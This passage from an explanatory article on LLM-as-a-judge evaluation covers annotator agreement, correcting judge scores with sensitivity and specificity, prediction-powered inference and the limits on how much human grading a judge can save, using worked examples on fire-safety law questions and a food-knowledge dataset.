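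Merging the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, raises both kappas to 0.67. The judge then matches the experts on 85.2% of the replies where the experts agreed with each other. It seems usable for deciding whether to keep a claim, but not for choosing among the four labels.

Low agreement among people can make the Alternative Annotator Test harder or easier to pass. If the judge is as inconsistent as the annotators, it needs more items to pass because the results are noisy. If it is much more consistent than the annotators, it can pass even with ε at zero. A researcher could therefore help a judge pass by hiring careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers always to report how well the annotators agreed. When agreement is low, they recommend more items and an ε of no more than 0.1.

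Annotators may disagree because a question has no settled answer, as with some of FmLAMA's ingredients, and then either verdict may be defensible. If they disagree because they were careless, their verdicts are a poor standard for any judge. In both cases, it helps to report how often the judge contradicts a unanimous group of people, because the judge is most likely to be wrong there.

### Correcting a score with the judge's error rates

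A judge with known error rates can still give a useful average. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, using the National Fire Agency's official answers as references. GPT-4o was the judge, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts on answers it had written itself. The kappa between the two researchers was 0.88. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the human ones, as percentages of all the answers.

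| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 0.553, so

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

This is respectable, but the judge's score of 62.1% is almost ten points below the human score of 72.0%. The gap arose because nearly all the judge's errors were false rejections. Chae and colleagues found that many of the false rejections occurred when the official answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail. The few false acceptances included vague answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

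Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 0.850. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or 0.968. If the true share of correct answers is T, the judge will accept

observed score = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the correct answers it accepts, and the second is the wrong ones. Solving for T gives the correction:

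T = (observed score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fire-safety answers, the corrected score is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.850 + 0.968 − 1), or 0.72. It matches the human score exactly because the error rates came from the same answers, so the match only checks the arithmetic. The correction is useful for answers that people haven't graded.

Chae and colleagues also report GPT-4o's scores, as graded by the same judge, under three conditions. The last column applies the correction to them.

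| What GPT-4o had when answering | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| No legal documents | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Documents found by a search program | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| The right documents | 59.0% | 68.2% |

The correction is largest for the highest score, because this judge wrongly rejects some correct answers and a better set of answers contains more of them. If the judge's error rates are the same in all three conditions, having the right documents improved GPT-4o's score by about 42 points, while the judge's scores show an improvement of only 34 or 35.

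The error rates are also estimates. If people had graded only 100 answers, the specificity would depend on 28 wrong ones, of which the judge would have accepted about one. A different sample might have included three false acceptances, and the bottom figure in the table would be 65.0% instead of 68.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore combines this correction with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both the judge's score and its error rates.

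The correction also depends on how the researcher chose the sample. Some studies, such as the one by Chauhan and colleagues, have people check equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. This finds errors efficiently but changes the mix of answers. With the fire-safety judge, sensitivity would appear to be 0.78 instead of 0.85, so the researcher would have to reweight the sample before using the correction.

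### When error rates differ between models or countries

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on those people graded. If those rates differ between groups, the correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 60% of the dishes from each of two countries, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers for both. It accepts 90% of the correct answers for country A but only 75% for country B, perhaps because it has less information about country B's food. A researcher who pools the two countries would estimate a sensitivity of 0.825.

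| | True score | Judge's score | Score after the pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 58% | 66.2% |
| Country B | 60% | 49% | 53.8% |
| Difference | 0 | 9 points | 12.4 points |

The correction has made the false difference larger because it divides every score by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is less than 1, so it enlarges all differences, real or not. With separate error rates for each country, the correction would give 60% for both.

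The same problem affects comparisons between models. Given the right documents, the Korean model Exaone 3.5 7.8B scored 47.3% on the fire-safety questions. Correcting for the judge's error rates on GPT-4o's answers would raise this to 53.9%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o. But if Exaone's answers contained more of the extra detail that the judge tends to penalise, the judge's sensitivity on them might be only 0.65. Exaone's corrected score would then be 71.3%, above GPT-4o's. The researchers checked only GPT-4o's answers, so the judge's error rates on Exaone's answers are unknown.

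*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology example in which several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. For one of the models, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was close to zero, so the judge accepted wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies small errors. In a mathematics example, the two models were nearly tied, and a modest remaining bias was enough to suggest a difference that wasn't there. The paper recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and treating a clear difference in these rates between models as a strong warning against using shared error rates.

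A researcher who can't afford many human grades for every group still has some options. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of the score, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of answer. For food, separate rates for exact matches and other answers would probably help, because a judge should make few mistakes on exact matches and many more on the rest. But this removes the problem only if the rates for each kind of answer are similar across countries.

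### Combining a few human grades with many judge verdicts

Another approach estimates the judge's average error directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a general method for combining a small set of reliable labels with a large set of machine predictions. For a judge's verdicts, the estimate is

score = judge's average on the ungraded answers + (human average − judge's average on the graded answers)

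On the fire-safety answers that people graded, the human average was 9.9 percentage points higher than the judge's. If the judge accepted 60% of several thousand new answers of the same kind, adding this difference would give an estimate of 69.9%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity would give 69.4%.

If the human-graded answers are a random sample of the whole set, this estimate has no systematic error, however bad the judge is. But a bad judge makes it less precise, and it may then be less precise than an estimate from the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At 0 the estimate uses only the human grades, and at 1 it is the formula above. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For the fire-safety judge it would be about 0.7.

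Each model or country still needs its own human grades. In the example of the two countries, adding the pooled average error of 6.5 points to both scores would leave the false difference at nine points, the same as without correction. The other correction would widen it to 12.4 points.

These methods correct averages, not individual verdicts, so they can't show which facts a model holds.

### How much human grading does a judge save?

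With a very large number of judge verdicts and the best weight, each human grade is worth as much as

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

human grades without a judge, where r is the correlation between human and judge verdicts on individual answers. For the fire-safety judge, r is 0.76 and the result is 2.3. To estimate a score of 72% to within five points either way, a researcher would normally need about 310 human grades. With this judge, about 132 would be enough.

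*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning studies in this way when the number of judge verdicts is limited. It warns that researchers who treat machine labels as human labels will collect too few human grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. This holds even with unlimited judge verdicts.

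To see why, take the judge's accuracy to be the share of its verdicts that are right, and suppose its verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers. The judge's errors are false acceptances and false rejections, and the model's wrong answers are either falsely accepted or correctly rejected. Subtracting the false acceptances from both totals leaves at least as many false rejections as correct ones, so at least half of the judge's rejections are mistakes. If the judge agrees with people more often than chance would predict, r² can't be higher than the share of its rejections that are right. So r² is at most 0.5, and each human grade is worth at most two.

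The savings can be much smaller than that. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge grades 95% of the answers correctly, wrongly rejecting 3% and wrongly accepting 2%. Each human grade would then be worth only about 1.4 grades used without the judge, so the judge would reduce the human work by little more than a quarter.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the human grades are correct, and that the graded answers are a random sample. Dorner and colleagues show that a slightly weaker limit still holds if the judge gives scores on a continuous scale. The limit applies only to unbiased methods. A researcher who accepts some bias, for instance by using shared error rates, could need fewer human grades but would risk the mistakes described above.

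The most important condition for factual probing is the judge's accuracy. A judge with a good reference answer may be right far more often than the tested model. The fire-safety judge was wrong on 11.7% of its verdicts, while people rejected 28.0% of the model's answers. The limit therefore doesn't apply, so the judge could save more than half of the human grading. In their own experiments, though, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. As the tested models improve, a judge with the same error rate saves less human grading.

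Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement is not enough to rank good models. If a judge agrees with people on 88.3% of answers, as the fire-safety judge did, its errors could raise or lower a model's score by up to 11.7 points. The judge could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even if they differ by as much as 23.4 points. To rank models that differ by a point or two, agreement would have to be above 99%, unless the researcher knows the judge's errors affect the models equally.

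A judge that grades by its own answers instead of a reference can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and two models each get right every question that the judge would get right. The better model's extra correct answers are then all on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them wrong and gives that model the lower score. When Llama-3 70B, which answered 79% of questions on the exam-style test MMLU correctly, graded ten leading models this way, their order changed a great deal.

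### What would the food study have had to report?

FmLAMA meets part of the standard that Calderon and colleagues set. Zhou and colleagues had three evaluators for each country, described how they recruited and instructed them, and reported how well the evaluators agreed. To apply the test, they would also have had to compare GPT-4o's verdict on each prediction with the three evaluators' verdicts. The natural result to report would be how many of the 14 countries GPT-4o passed in. Since the evaluators were crowd workers with only moderate agreement, ε should be no more than 0.1.

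Some countries have too few dishes for this test. If Greek dishes have about two listed ingredients each, like the dataset as a whole, Greece has only about 43 predictions to compare. Suppose GPT-4o contradicted all three evaluators on five of them, and each evaluator was also alone in their verdict on five. GPT-4o would be as good as the evaluators, but the p-value would be about 0.09, so it would fail the test. If people and GPT-4o graded the top five predictions for every Greek dish, there would be 105 items to compare, but verdicts on the same dish are likely to be related, so they would provide somewhat less evidence than 105 independent verdicts.

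Passing the test would not be enough to support the comparison between countries, because GPT-4o's strictness varied between them. The study would also need to report false acceptances and false rejections for each country, preferably without the direct matches, and the number of "Maybe" verdicts. If Zhou and colleagues kept each evaluator's verdicts for Llama3, they could calculate all of this without new human grading.

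A researcher who used GPT-4o to grade the other seven models would still need some new human grades for each, because GPT-4o's error rates on Llama3's predictions may not apply to weaker models. The number would depend on how well GPT-4o agrees with people on individual answers. If its kappa with them were 0.57, the evaluators' average with each other, and it accepted about as many answers as they did, each human grade would be worth about 1.5 grades used without the judge. The researcher would then need about a third fewer human grades, which at the rates Zhou and colleagues paid would reduce the cost of grading the seven models from about £1,850 to about £1,250.
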